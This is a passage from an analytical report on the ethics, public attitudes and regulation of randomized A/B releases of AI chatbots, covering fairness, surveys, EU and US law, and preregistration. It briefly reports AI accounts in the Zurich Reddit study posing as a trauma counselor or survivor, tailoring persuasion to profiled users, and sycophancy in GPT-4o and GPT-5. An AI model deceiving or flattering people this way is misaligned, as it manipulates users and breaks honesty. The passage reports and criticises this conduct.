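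| Justice | Leave vulnerable people out, protect them further or make sure they particularly benefit; share risks and benefits fairly; reverse any harm, or compensate for it if that is impossible |

He doesn't intend these as a checklist, and thinks stronger moral reasons can override any of them. Some are harder to meet in certain settings. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies the framework to AI at work, where an employee may be unable to withdraw from a system her employer has chosen.

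Van de Poel and Meyer agree that an ordinary release can expose people to unknown risks without their consent, and that calling it a product launch doesn't make it safer. But van de Poel is describing trial and error, and doesn't ask for a comparison group. A company could therefore meet all sixteen of van de Poel's conditions and still be unable to tell which harms its release had caused. Random assignment would provide the comparison group needed to identify them.

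Meyer and van de Poel disagree more seriously about who should approve an experiment. Meyer would let low-risk tests go ahead after review by a suitable board, while van de Poel wants democratic approval. The better choice depends on who bears the risk. A review board seems sufficient for testing the wording of a message that only users see, but not for testing a model that could help someone attack a power grid. Legislators can't vote on every chatbot update, but they could set rules for whole classes of tests.

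Compensation is also difficult. If 10 million people get each version, and 400 are harmed on B and 300 on A, then B has caused about 100 extra harms, but nobody can tell which of the 400 people would have been fine on A. The company could pay each of them a quarter of their loss, which would leave the 100 badly undercompensated, or pay all 400 in full.

### Equal chances and unequal outcomes

People often think a lottery is fair because everyone has the same chance. The philosopher John Broome has examined when that is a good reason to use one, starting with *Selecting people randomly* (1984). According to Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly*, Broome's theory is that fairness means treating equal claims equally. A person has a claim to something if others owe it to her, not merely if it would benefit her. If two people have equal claims to a good that only one can have, giving it to neither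 would be perfectly fair but wasteful. A lottery is the next fairest option because, although only one person gets the good, both have an equal chance of getting it.

In *The Equality of Lotteries*, Saunders argues that when people have equal claims, a lottery is better than an auction because it keeps out unjust influences. He discusses the English city of Brighton and Hove, which caused an outcry by using a lottery to allocate school places. A company that gives early access to subscribers on its most expensive plan is running something like an auction, so Saunders's argument is a good reason to use a lottery instead when the company can't serve everyone at once.

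Broome's theory gives less support to an experiment when there is no shortage. If the company could give B to everyone, it could treat people equally by giving everyone A or everyone B, and a random split is less fair than either. By this standard, even giving everyone a harmful version would be perfectly fair, though plainly bad. So the justification for the split has to come from what the company will learn. Once the company has good reason to let only some people go first, a lottery is a fair way to decide who bears that burden.

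The people who come to harm may still want to know why it had to be them. Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that whoever runs a lottery should be able to tell the losers truthfully that they could easily have won. He discusses a vaccine given to a million children who would otherwise die. It saves 999,000 and kills 1,000 whose genes make them vulnerable, but nobody can identify these children in time. Beforehand, each child seems to face a 1-in-1,000 risk of death. The philosopher Johann Frick thinks this is morally no different from a vaccine that kills 1,000 children purely at random. Spiekermann disagrees, because the vulnerable children never had a chance of surviving.

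A harmful chatbot may be more like the vaccine with hidden victims, since it probably does most damage to people with some weakness that neither they nor the company know about. B is certain to reach these people if the company gives it to everyone, but a coin toss gives each of them a real chance of getting A during the test. The company can then truthfully tell someone B harmed that he could easily have had A. That explains why he got B and someone else didn't, but not why anyone was given B at all. The company should also make a new draw for each test so that the same people don't go first every time.

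Whether a company may put people at risk for the sake of later users depends partly on whether those people will be among the later users. Suppose 500 million people use A, and the company is 70% sure that B is worse. It gives B to 10 million of them for a month, compares them with 10 million on A, and then gives everyone the safer version for a second month. At the earlier rates, each user has a 2% chance of getting B in the first month, which adds an expected 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008 harms per 100,000. There is a 30% chance that B is safer and everyone gets it in the second month, which prevents an expected 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 harms per 100,000. So before the draw, every user who will stay for both months can expect to gain far more than she loses.

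A student who uses the chatbot only in the month of her exams bears the risk and gets none of the benefit. Because of cases like this, Meyer limits her argument to people with a continuing relationship with the company. Freedman is stricter and thinks a doctor shouldn't offer a treatment she judges inferior by professional standards, even if the patient would accept it for the good of science. On his view, the calculation can't justify the test unless a reasonable share of experts would choose B.

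### The cost of waiting

People in a control group may miss out on a benefit. If B prevents one harm per 100,000 users a month, keeping 5% of 500 million users on A for six months allows 1,500 harms that B would have prevented. This is a serious reason to keep the control group small and to end it early if B proves clearly better. But delaying B for everyone by just one month to run more laboratory tests would allow 5,000 harms.

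AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* makes a broader case against delay. It was written in mid-2026, when Anthropic had been using its Claude Mythos model internally for four months without releasing it to the public. The author worries that during a delay, a company can use its strongest model to build an even stronger one while the public and most policymakers don't know what AI can do, and that power becomes concentrated in fewer hands. The author accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short run, but tentatively recommends against delaying a public release unless the company also slows its development and internal use of AI.

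This objection is stronger against long tests on a few people than against small holdout groups. The public can see what a new model does if 95% of users have it, but the author thinks most of the benefits of a public release are lost if only a few selected partners have it.

### Two crisis messages

Suppose a company has written two messages for people who seem suicidal. One immediately gives the number of a crisis line. The other first asks whether the person is safe right now, then gives the number. Specialists disagree about which is better, because the first is faster but the second may feel less dismissive.

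The company has to use some message, and either one would be acceptable for everyone, so the argument for randomizing fully applies. It shouldn't ask for consent at that moment, because a form could delay help. It can mention such tests in its general settings, let people opt out there, and have clinicians and people who have survived a suicidal crisis review the plan. Meyer and Freedman give no reason to object to this test, and van de Poel would mainly want users to have a say in how it runs. If the company picks a message by intuition, it may well choose the worse one and use it for years.

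### A safeguard that already works

Now suppose good trials have shown that a filter for chatbot replies that encourage delusions reduces the resulting harm from 10 to 6 cases per 100,000 users a year, with few drawbacks. If the company wants to keep a million people without the filter for a year to measure its long-term effects, it should expect about 40 more of them to come to harm.

The company can't justify withholding the filter from some people by saying that they would be no worse off than last year. It can now protect them at little cost, and leaving everyone unprotected would be unacceptable, so the argument for randomizing doesn't apply. *Duty and healing*, an account of Freedman's work, similarly concludes that researchers may not give patients a placebo when a proven treatment exists. The company could instead compare the filter with a stricter one.

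Whether assigning a safeguard by lot is fair depends largely on how good the evidence for it is. If the earlier trials showed only that the chatbot wrote fewer worrying replies, experts might reasonably doubt that the filter helps people, just as doctors should have doubted that suppressing irregular heartbeats would save lives. A lottery is also easier to justify when the safeguard is scarce. If human reviewers can cover only half of all accounts this month, choosing those accounts by lot is fair and automatically provides a comparison group. Software safeguards are rarely scarce in this way.

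### Early access to a hacking model

Suppose a company has a model that is very good at finding security flaws. The company has vetted 1,000 organizations that want to use the model for defense, but it can serve only 200 in the first month.

An equal lottery would be fair if the applicants' claims were equal, but they may not be. One applicant might maintain software that runs in most of the world's hospitals, and another might protect a chain of gyms. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), Broome considers a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that we should save the five anyway, because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. By the same reasoning, the company should skip the lottery and admit the applicants whose access would protect the most people.

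The company can hold a lottery for the remaining organizations, and needn't give them all the same odds of early access. Regional hospitals might get a 40% chance and small retailers a 10% chance. As long as the company records these odds, it can compare hospitals with hospitals and retailers with retailers to learn whether early access helped them fix more flaws.

The lottery can't justify releasing the model. If someone steals or misuses it, the victims could be anywhere, and they had no part in the draw. For a danger of that size, van de Poel's demand for public approval is more convincing than Meyer's reliance on a review board. But the 800 organizations still waiting are also at risk, because attackers may soon have a model just as good. The company should therefore admit them as soon as it can serve them, even if another month of waiting would make the comparison more precise.

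## Do people object to being experimented on?

Many people object to an experiment even when they would accept either version being tested. But few say that random assignment bothers them. In surveys, they complain about missing consent and about researchers using people as guinea pigs. In the best-known public controversies, they were angry about secrecy, false identities or a product that had got worse. A company that announced a safety experiment in advance could avoid some of these objections but not all.

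### Is a test worse than what it tests?

The main evidence is a set of 16 survey experiments with 5,873 people that Meyer, Chabris and colleagues published in 2019. The experiments covered nine subjects, including hospital safety, retirement plans and autonomous vehicles. Each person read about one decision and rated how appropriate it was, from 1 to 5.

In one scenario, a hospital director wants to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of the standard safety precautions. Some people read that the director would print the precautions on every doctor's ID badge, and rated this 3.93 on average. Others read that the director would hang a poster in every treatment room, and rated this 4.35. The rest read that the director would randomly assign patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster, and rated this 2.74. Some of this last group also read that the hospital would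 later adopt whichever reminder saved more lives, but this didn't significantly change the ratings.

In four of the studies, the researchers sorted the reasons people gave for their ratings. Of those who rated an experiment, 24% complained about experimenting on people or "playing with lives", and 18% about the lack of consent or notice. At most 6% in any of the four studies objected to randomization. Hardly anyone made these complaints about giving everybody the badge or everybody the poster, although the patients hadn't consented to that either.

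Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) offer a simpler explanation in *Experimentation Aversion*. If a lottery gives people either a dessert with peanuts or one with milk, people with peanut allergies and people who can't digest milk can both reasonably object to it. More people will therefore object to the lottery than to either dessert, even if nobody minds lotteries in themselves.

In the scenario on autonomous vehicles, 11.5% of people objected to one policy, 19% to the other, and 28% to a test of the two. If nobody objected to both policies, 11.5 + 19 = 30.5% would object to at least one of them, which is more than enough to explain the 28% who objected to the test. The same calculation can explain the objections in five of the other six scenarios that Dietvorst and colleagues reanalyzed, and in the sixth it falls short by only 0.3 percentage points. The assumption is extreme, since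 some people surely dislike both policies, but the percentages alone can't rule it out.

It is fairer to compare a person's rating of the experiment with their rating of whichever policy they like less. Meyer's participants had each rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues paired ratings from different people. They used a new survey of 99 people to estimate how closely one person's two ratings agree. Across the seven scenarios, the experiments averaged 3.48 and the lower-rated policy in each pair averaged 3.44, so this comparison showed no aversion to experiments. Meyer's team denied that the reanalysis corrected a mistake, and said it combined new and old data to reach a different conclusion.

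The hospital scenario was not among the seven, but Dietvorst and colleagues attribute its result to its wording. Only the people who read about the experiment learned that the director had two reminders available and would give each patient just one. To them, the director could seem to be letting patients die to save the cost of some posters.

### Asking one person about all three

The obvious way to settle the statistical dispute was to have each person rate both policies and the experiment. Heck, Chabris and colleagues, including Meyer, did this with 1,955 people in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020).

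| Scenario | Rating of less-liked policy | Rating of experiment | Ranked experiment best | Ranked experiment worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety reminders | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 46% |
| Drugs at a walk-in clinic | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% | 37% |
| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% | 49% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% | 31% |

In four of the five scenarios, people rated the experiment lower than whichever policy they liked less. Two of these, genetic testing and retirement plans, were among the seven where the aversion had seemed to disappear. Across all five, 24% of people objected to the experiment but to neither policy. These results show that the peanut explanation can't fully explain the aversion, though the new design doesn't fix the wording of the hospital scenario.

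People are also divided over experiments. In one case, people were asked about a walk-in clinic where patients already got one of two blood pressure drugs depending on which doctor was free. Most ranked a proper test of the drugs as the best of three options, but many others disliked it so much that it had the lowest average rating.

In 2023, Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis reported one direct replication of the earlier work and six looser ones. The same aversion appeared in the direct replication but not consistently in the looser ones, and they concluded that the effect was neither generalizable nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the looser versions changed too many things at once. Participants judged several hospitals instead of one doctor's decision, on six measures instead of one, and the long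 descriptions may have made them stop paying attention. Aversion also appeared on only some of the measures.

Bas and colleagues are right that these results can't show which change mattered. But if a longer description and a few extra questions can make the effect disappear, the effect is a poor basis for predicting how the public will react to a particular experiment. Only a weaker version of the original claim holds up, which is that some people reliably dislike some experiments more than any of the options being tested, and nobody can yet predict which experiments those will be.

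### Disapproving, then choosing it anyway

People may also disapprove of an experiment and still want someone to run it. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about a program that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. The program could send a letter stressing what households would lose by not taking part, put a physical reminder inside the refrigerator, or assign one or the other at random. The random test was picked by 39% of people asked which option was morally most appropriate, and by 69% of a similar group asked which one a policymaker should choose.

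Chlond and colleagues then gave 500 people a real decision. Each knew that their vote might be drawn and applied to 200 households. This time 72% chose the test, as did 67% of 75 welfare officials and staff of a charity that manages the program.

Some participants could earn money later by predicting how well each method worked, so they had a selfish reason to want the information. But raising their chance of an invitation to that later session from 10% to 90% had no significant effect on their votes. A bigger limitation is that they were choosing for other people, and the worst possible outcome was a less effective letter. The study shows that moral disapproval is a weak guide to what people will support, but it doesn't show that chatbot users would willingly join a test of which version causes fewer suicides.

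None of these studies asked about chatbots. The closest topic they covered was autonomous vehicles, and the results conflict. In Heck and colleagues' American survey, 42% ranked the test of vehicles best, while only 21% of Germans in Chlond and colleagues' survey thought it the most moral option. The difference could come from the country or from the question. In the German survey, support for tests was lower when people considered the subject morally charged and when they thought experts already knew the answer. Both could reduce support for a safety experiment. A company that has just told the public how thoroughly it tested a model will struggle to explain that it doesn't know whether the model is safer than the last one.

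### Facebook and Reddit

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of about 690,000 people. It hid some cheerful posts from one group and some gloomy posts from another, then counted the emotional words people used in their own posts. People who saw fewer cheerful posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote. Facebook hadn't told the users about the experiment, and when researchers from the company and Cornell University published the results in June 2014, there was an international outcry.

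Meyer and colleagues see the same pattern in this episode as in their surveys, because critics condemned a brief comparison of versions and said little about the feed that Facebook imposes on everyone. Dietvorst and colleagues think people objected to the versions themselves. They give the example of the dating site OkCupid, which lied to some customers about how well they matched a possible partner. They argue that lying to everyone would have angered people just as much.

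The Facebook case can't settle whether people object to being experimented on, because several things were wrong with it at once. Facebook had kept the experiment secret, had tried to change people's moods, and had mixed motives. Adam Kramer, the Facebook researcher who led the study, said afterwards that the company wanted to know whether friends' good news made people feel left out, and also whether friends' bad news drove people away from Facebook. We also hear mainly from people who were angry enough to write about it.

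A clearer case is that of the University of Zurich, whose researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts from November 2024 to March 2025 on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The researchers used other AI models to guess users' age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their past posts, and tailored some replies to those guesses. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analyzed 1,532 of the comments and found that the AI claimed an identity in 43% of them, such as a trauma counselor, an immigrant or a survivor of some ordeal.

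The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment was over, and the moderators told users in April 2025. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", Reddit banned the accounts, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, people objected to hidden automation, invented identities and profiling without consent. Comparing different kinds of reply was hardly the problem, because all of these objections would still have applied if everyone had received the same kind of tailored reply.

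### Claude Code

Anthropic's Claude Code can write a plan for the user to approve before it changes any code. In March 2026, a user complained in a blog post that these plans had become much worse. When asked why, Claude had cited instructions to keep plans under 40 lines, leave out the background and cut explanations before cutting file names. The user accused Anthropic of silently experimenting on its customers and compared it to Meta.

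The engineer responsible replied in a public discussion of the post. Newer models seemed to need less guidance, so the engineer had wanted to see whether shorter plans would produce similar results while letting people work longer before reaching their usage limits. The blogger and a few thousand others had received the shortest version. Early data showed little effect on usage limits, and the engineer had ended the test. The engineer also acknowledged that plans have a second purpose, giving people confidence in what the model is about to do. A count of how often people reach their limits doesn't measure that confidence.

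Others in the discussion thought the complaint was exaggerated, since large technology companies run thousands of such tests at once. But several people asked for a way to opt out. One had spent hundreds of hours building a workflow with Claude that an unexpected change could disrupt for days. Another pointed out that a firm can't measure what Claude Code does for it if Anthropic may be secretly varying the product. A third worried about the same practice in hiring, where two applicants for the same job might face different versions.

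A month later, Anthropic's pricing page listed Claude Code only on plans costing $100 or $200 a month, though it had been part of the $20 plan the day before. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, could find no announcement. Anthropic's head of growth then explained that the company was running a small test on about 2% of new sign-ups, but the page had alarmed far more people than were in the test, and Anthropic backed down within hours.

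Criticism of Anthropic now goes beyond particular tests. In *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, written for *The New Republic* as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, Barnes (2026) credits Anthropic with trying to make its products safe but warns that "troubling questions remain". Van de Poel would call the release of any poorly understood technology an experiment. Randomizing releases makes the experiment harder to overlook, so a company that does it may attract more blame.

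### What an announced safety experiment would avoid

The objection to deception is the easiest to avoid, because a company can compare two versions of a chatbot without lying to anyone. It would have to give up experiments that depend on deception, like the one on Reddit, where people had to believe they were arguing with a human.

Announcing the experiment also removes the complaint about secrecy, and letting people opt out partly addresses the one about consent. It is uncertain how much less people would then object, because Meyer's scenarios never mentioned whether anyone would be told or asked for consent. Rethinking Clinical Trials, summarizing a talk by Meyer, suggests telling patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and asking them to help find out. Keeping the experiment secret, as some companies may prefer, is especially risky with a chatbot because it may reveal its instructions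 to any user who asks.

Suspicion about the company's motive is harder to remove. Counting hospital admissions serves a better purpose than counting return visits, but explaining a test's purpose barely improved its rating in Meyer's surveys. People also have more reason to distrust a company with something to sell than an imaginary hospital director. They might trust the company's motive more if it said before the test which harms it would count and let outsiders check the results. But the suspicion would be justified if the company also chose the winner by approval ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

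Even if the company announces the test, one group will get the worse version, since the company runs the test to find out which version that is. But the company can avoid much of what annoyed Claude Code's users. People in a holdout group keep a product they already know, though some will still resent waiting for the new version. Keeping both versions unchanged during the test would also make the product more predictable than it is now.

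Some people would still object to being assigned a version by chance. In practice, they may mind that less than seeing a colleague use a different tool without either of them knowing why. Assigning whole firms to one version would avoid this problem. It wouldn't help job applicants whom different employers screen with different versions, so a company should leave hiring tools out of the experiment unless it can give every applicant for the same job the same version.

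## What do laws and regulators allow, and who sees the results?

In Europe and the United States, a company usually needs no permission from its users or a regulator to decide by lottery who gets a new chatbot. Laws that require consent mainly cover medical products, government-funded research and, in the European Union (EU), tests of certain AI systems before they go on sale. Few regulators ask companies to randomize anything, and none appears to require it for a general chatbot. Companies can usually keep the results private.

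### Testing high-risk AI in the EU

The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, grade exams or help decide who gets credit. Laboratory tests of these systems are exempt, but a company that wants to try a system on real people before putting it on the market has to follow Article 60 of the Act. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended these tests to AI in some products that have their own safety laws, including medical devices. It also let member states permit similar tests in another group of products, including cars and aircraft.

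The amended text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, contains several conditions that would shape a randomized trial:

| Condition | Effect on a randomized trial |
|---|---|
| A national regulator approves a written plan beforehand (in some countries, 30 days without an answer counts as approval) | The company has to settle its method, population and dates in advance |
| The test lasts at most six months, plus one extension of six months | A holdout group can last a year at most |
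| People give informed consent | The result applies only to people who agree |
| People can withdraw at any time and have their data deleted | Harms may disappear from the data |
| People can reverse or disregard what the AI decides or recommends | A hiring score qualifies more easily than a conversation |
| The company reports serious incidents, and tells the regulator the final outcome | The regulator learns the result, but the public may not |

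Before people consent, the company must tell them the test's purpose, how long it will last, how they can leave and how they can get a decision reversed, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 61*. The list doesn't include which version each person will get, so the company can apparently get everyone's consent first and then assign versions at random.

That order matters because people who agree to a test may face different risks from those who don't. Suppose half of all applicants would agree, and the old version harms 2 per 1,000 of them and 6 per 1,000 of the rest. If the company asks for consent only from people assigned to the new version, and compares those who agree with everyone on the old one, it will find 2 harms per 1,000 with the new version and 4 with the old, even if the two are equally harmful.

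The right to deletion can distort a trial too. Suppose 30 of 10,000 people come to harm on the old version and 40 of 10,000 on the new one. If half of those 40 leave and have their data deleted, the company will count only 20 and conclude that the new version is a third safer. It could avoid this by recording the total harms in each group every week, since a total that identifies nobody isn't personal data.

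A company can also test a system in a regulatory sandbox, a program in which a regulator supervises a new product's development. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* gives member states until August 2, 2027 to have at least one running. The EU's AI Office may open another for systems it supervises itself, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If the company follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, the regulator can't fine it for breaking the AI Act, but the company is still liable to anyone it harms.

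Most of the releases discussed so far fall outside these rules. A general chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, and Article 60 covers only tests run before a system goes on the market. So OpenAI could randomly assign ChatGPT's existing users to two models without asking for the consent that Article 60 requires.

The new testing provisions in the 2026 amendments have applied since August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. But the amendments also delayed the main duties for high-risk uses such as hiring by sixteen months, to December 2, 2027, as *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. Until then, a company seems to face more requirements under the Act if it tests a new hiring tool on consenting applicants than if it starts selling the tool without such a test.

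### Data protection and the Digital Services Act

European data protection law applies to every chatbot, whether high-risk or not. A company needs a legal basis for using personal data. For an ordinary A/B test, it can often argue that its legitimate interest in improving the product is enough, without users' consent. But health data have extra protection, and using them usually requires explicit consent or a specific exemption in law. A classifier that flags users who may be planning suicide produces health data, so a company faces more legal obstacles in counting suicidal crises than in counting thumbs-up ratings.

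The 2026 amendments let more companies use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. This might help a company check whether a chatbot treats ethnic groups equally, but not whether it makes users in every group more depressed. In a real-world test, the company may also have to ask for consent twice, because the European Commission's *Recital 141* distinguishes consent to take part from consent to the use of personal data.

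Another law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), imposes extra duties on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in this group. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* reports that it had 159 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

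OpenAI will then have to assess the serious risks of its service, including risks to mental health, at least once a year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. It will have to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The DSA mentions testing algorithms as one way to reduce risk, but it doesn't mention control groups. An auditor could still ask how OpenAI knows that a safeguard works, and a randomized test would be the best answer. How much the Commission will expect is unclear. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that many questions will be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service.

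### Why American research rules miss most product tests

The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with human subjects, covers studies that federal agencies run or pay for. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A test that a company funds itself to decide which version to release usually falls outside the rule on both counts.

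A review board may have little to do when a company runs its own experiment. Cornell's board decided that the university's rules didn't cover Facebook's experiment with emotional posts, because Facebook had run it for its own purposes. The journal that published the results later expressed concern about consent, but acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow the Common Rule.

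Maryland is an exception because, since 2002, its law has applied the Common Rule to research on people regardless of who funds it. The law professor James Grimmelmann argued in 2014 that Facebook and OkCupid had broken this law, but the state took no action against them.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has stricter rules, which also apply to privately funded studies. A company that tests an unapproved medical device on people generally needs approval from a review board and, if the device poses a significant risk, from the FDA. Participants must normally give informed consent, though since January 2024 a board has been able to waive this for some minimal-risk studies.

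Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression would count, but a general chatbot that depressed people confide in usually wouldn't. A company might need a review board's approval to compare two crisis messages in the depression chatbot but no approval to compare them in the general one, even if far more people in crisis use the general one.

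A bill called the DETOUR Act would change this. Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced it in 2019 and have reintroduced it since, but Congress hasn't passed it. The original version would have stopped services with more than 100 million users from dividing people into groups for behavioral experiments without each person's informed consent. It would also have required these services to set up independent review boards and regularly tell users about experiments meant to increase engagement.

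The disclosure and the boards would address much of the anger over secret tests. But under the consent rule, a company could still give everybody an untested version without asking, while it would need permission to give that version to half of them and measure the difference. The rule would write into law what Meyer calls the A/B illusion. A company that found consent too troublesome would probably keep releasing new versions and stop measuring their effects, so a rule that allowed low-risk safety tests with public notice and an opt-out would protect people better.

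State laws on chatbots and children mostly require particular safeguards and don't deal with experiments. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. A company could compare hourly reminders with three-hourly ones, but it couldn't legally have a group with none. Because every group must get the required safeguard, it is impossible to measure in California whether the safeguard does any good, so legislators should ideally arrange a trial before they write it into law.

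### Does any regulator ask for a lottery?

Drug regulators come closest to requiring randomized trials before release. The FDA usually expects them before it approves a new drug. But it clears many AI medical devices, often without a randomized trial, because they are similar enough to a device already on sale.

Financial regulators have sometimes randomized their own rules. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American stock markets, suspended certain limits on short selling (betting that a share price will fall) for about a third of 3,000 large companies. It ranked the companies by trading volume and took every third one, which is nearly as good as choosing at random. After studying the results, the SEC removed the limits for all companies in 2007.

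*Randomizing Law* (Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin, 2011) argues that governments should test laws this way much more often, by randomly assigning people, firms or places to different rules. An AI regulator couldn't copy the SEC exactly, because there are only a handful of leading AI companies to assign. But it could require each large company to randomize its own users between two safeguards, measure the same outcomes as the others and pool the results. Pooling would also address the shortage of cases that makes rare harms hard to study.

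Since late 2025, the AI Live Testing program at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks and insurers, has helped firms such as NatWest, Monzo and Santander test AI that they are about to use, or already use, with real customers. Firms don't have to randomize to take part, but the FCA has used randomized trials before. It once had insurers add last year's price to renewal letters for randomly chosen customers, in trials with more than 300,000 people. In home insurance, the change led 11% to 18% more customers to switch or negotiate, and the FCA then made it compulsory. It could ask banks to test an AI adviser in the same way.

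Regulators tend to reduce human oversight in stages rather than randomize releases. In a pilot that Utah began in October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments from a short list without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). No control group has been reported.

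Loosening oversight in steps is sensible, since it limits the damage from early mistakes. But by the rule of three, even if none of the first 100 patients were seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without serious harm, it could still be as high as 0.6%. The physicians' checks also show only whether a doctor accepts the AI's choice, and a doctor who sees the AI's prescription first may be inclined to agree with it. If Utah randomly assigned willing patients to the AI or to an ordinary appointment, it could compare how many got better and how many had side effects. Waiting for an appointment would matter little for patients with acne.

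Rules for the most powerful models focus on laboratory tests, security and incident reports. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to explain how it meets California's law on frontier AI and an EU code of practice. The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and describes how the company reports on its models and uses outside experts. Randomized release would be the wrong way to study most of these harms. Manipulation is the most likely exception, because a company could randomly assign users to different versions and compare how often they change their minds or spend money after talking to each one. American officials have also influenced who gets a model first, as with GPT-5.6, but they approved customers individually, so customers with early access can't be fairly compared with those without it.

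### Why governments prefer to give something to everyone

Norwegian agencies have tried randomization more often than agencies in most other countries. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* (Gopinathan, Elgersma and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a 2023 survey of several of them by the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. Three agencies had each run more than 15 randomized trials in five years. Yet when a program's effects were uncertain, agencies across the government had found it easier to introduce the program on a large scale than to phase it in so that researchers could study it.

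One reason is that politicians want to be seen to act and want answers sooner than a trial can provide them. They can also disrupt a trial while it is running. Norwegian researchers were studying the effect of having two teachers in a class when the government introduced a national limit on pupils per teacher. Schools in the control group got more teachers too, so the researchers had to limit their conclusions to the first two grades. A company could similarly disrupt its own experiment by responding to a rival's launch and giving everyone the new version early.

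Norwegian law also gives eligible people a right to welfare benefits, so a control group can't get less than the existing benefit. Testing an additional benefit is less of a problem. When the government wanted to test a grant for workers' training, an independent legal review concluded that the government could lawfully give the grant to only some people, because the trial expanded opportunities and might eventually improve them for everyone. A randomized AI release is similar if the people who wait for the new version still have one that the company could acceptably have left in place.

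Consent was harder to deal with, because Norwegian officials have generally read the law on health research as requiring it from every participant. This prevented the institute from running several trials of infection control. When studies placed similar burdens on participants, whether they needed consent depended mostly on whether researchers measured health. Like European data protection law, these rules made the most important outcomes the hardest to measure. The government has since proposed letting researchers do without consent if the study carries little or no risk, getting consent from enough people is difficult or impossible, and society stands to benefit significantly.

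An organization can still accept a randomized rollout even if it is worried about its sales. In 2020 the Norwegian parliament let the state-owned alcohol shops open an hour longer on Saturdays. The institute wanted the shops to introduce the change at random. The chain feared complaints from customers in areas that had to wait for the longer hours, so researchers offered it five designs and explained the advantages of each. It chose to extend the hours in three phases, randomly assigning trading districts to a phase but leaving out the largest cities. The chain later said it agreed partly because the researchers listened to its concerns, the plan was easy to explain, and managers and unions supported it.

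The institute left out the cities, so the result may not apply to them, but the comparison was fair everywhere else. An AI company might make a similar concession by letting its largest customers choose their own release dates and randomizing the dates for the rest.

### Experiments nobody else sees

Most A/B tests at technology companies never become public. A company has no duty to publish a test of button colors, and few people would be interested in the results. Secrecy matters more when a test measures harm, because the company can publish the results that make it look safe and withhold the rest.

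Selective publication can make evidence misleading, as it has in medicine. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared 74 trials in the FDA's files with what doctors could read in journals. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Journals never published 22 of the other 36, and they published 11 in a way that made the drug appear to work. As a result, 94% of the trials in journals appeared to have succeeded, although the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive.

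A company can produce the same distortion from a single experiment. If a new version has no effect on any of 20 unrelated harms, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear significantly lower by luck (1 − 0.975²⁰). If the company announces only that one, readers will think it has made progress. OpenAI reported in GPT-5's system card that sycophancy fell in A/B tests, and it probably did. But readers can't tell whether OpenAI measured other harms in the same tests, or whether any of them rose.

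The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publicly record which outcomes they will count and how they will analyze them before they begin, so that others can notice if they change the plan later. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Researchers had to start registering these trials in 2000. Of 30 trials published before then, 17 found a significant benefit in their main outcome, compared with only 2 of 25 published afterwards. Researchers who have named their main outcome in advance can't quietly replace it with a better-looking one, though treatments may also have become harder to improve on.

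The AI Act already comes close to requiring preregistration for real-world tests. The company has to write a plan stating the test's objectives, methods and population, and register the test in an EU database. But under the European Commission's *Article 71*, only regulators and the Commission can see the registration unless the company agrees to make it public. Similarly, the regulator publishes its final report on a sandbox project only if the company consents. A company could therefore finish a disappointing test without outside researchers ever learning of it. Making the registration public, perhaps after a few months' delay, would be a small burden and would at least let researchers see which results were missing.

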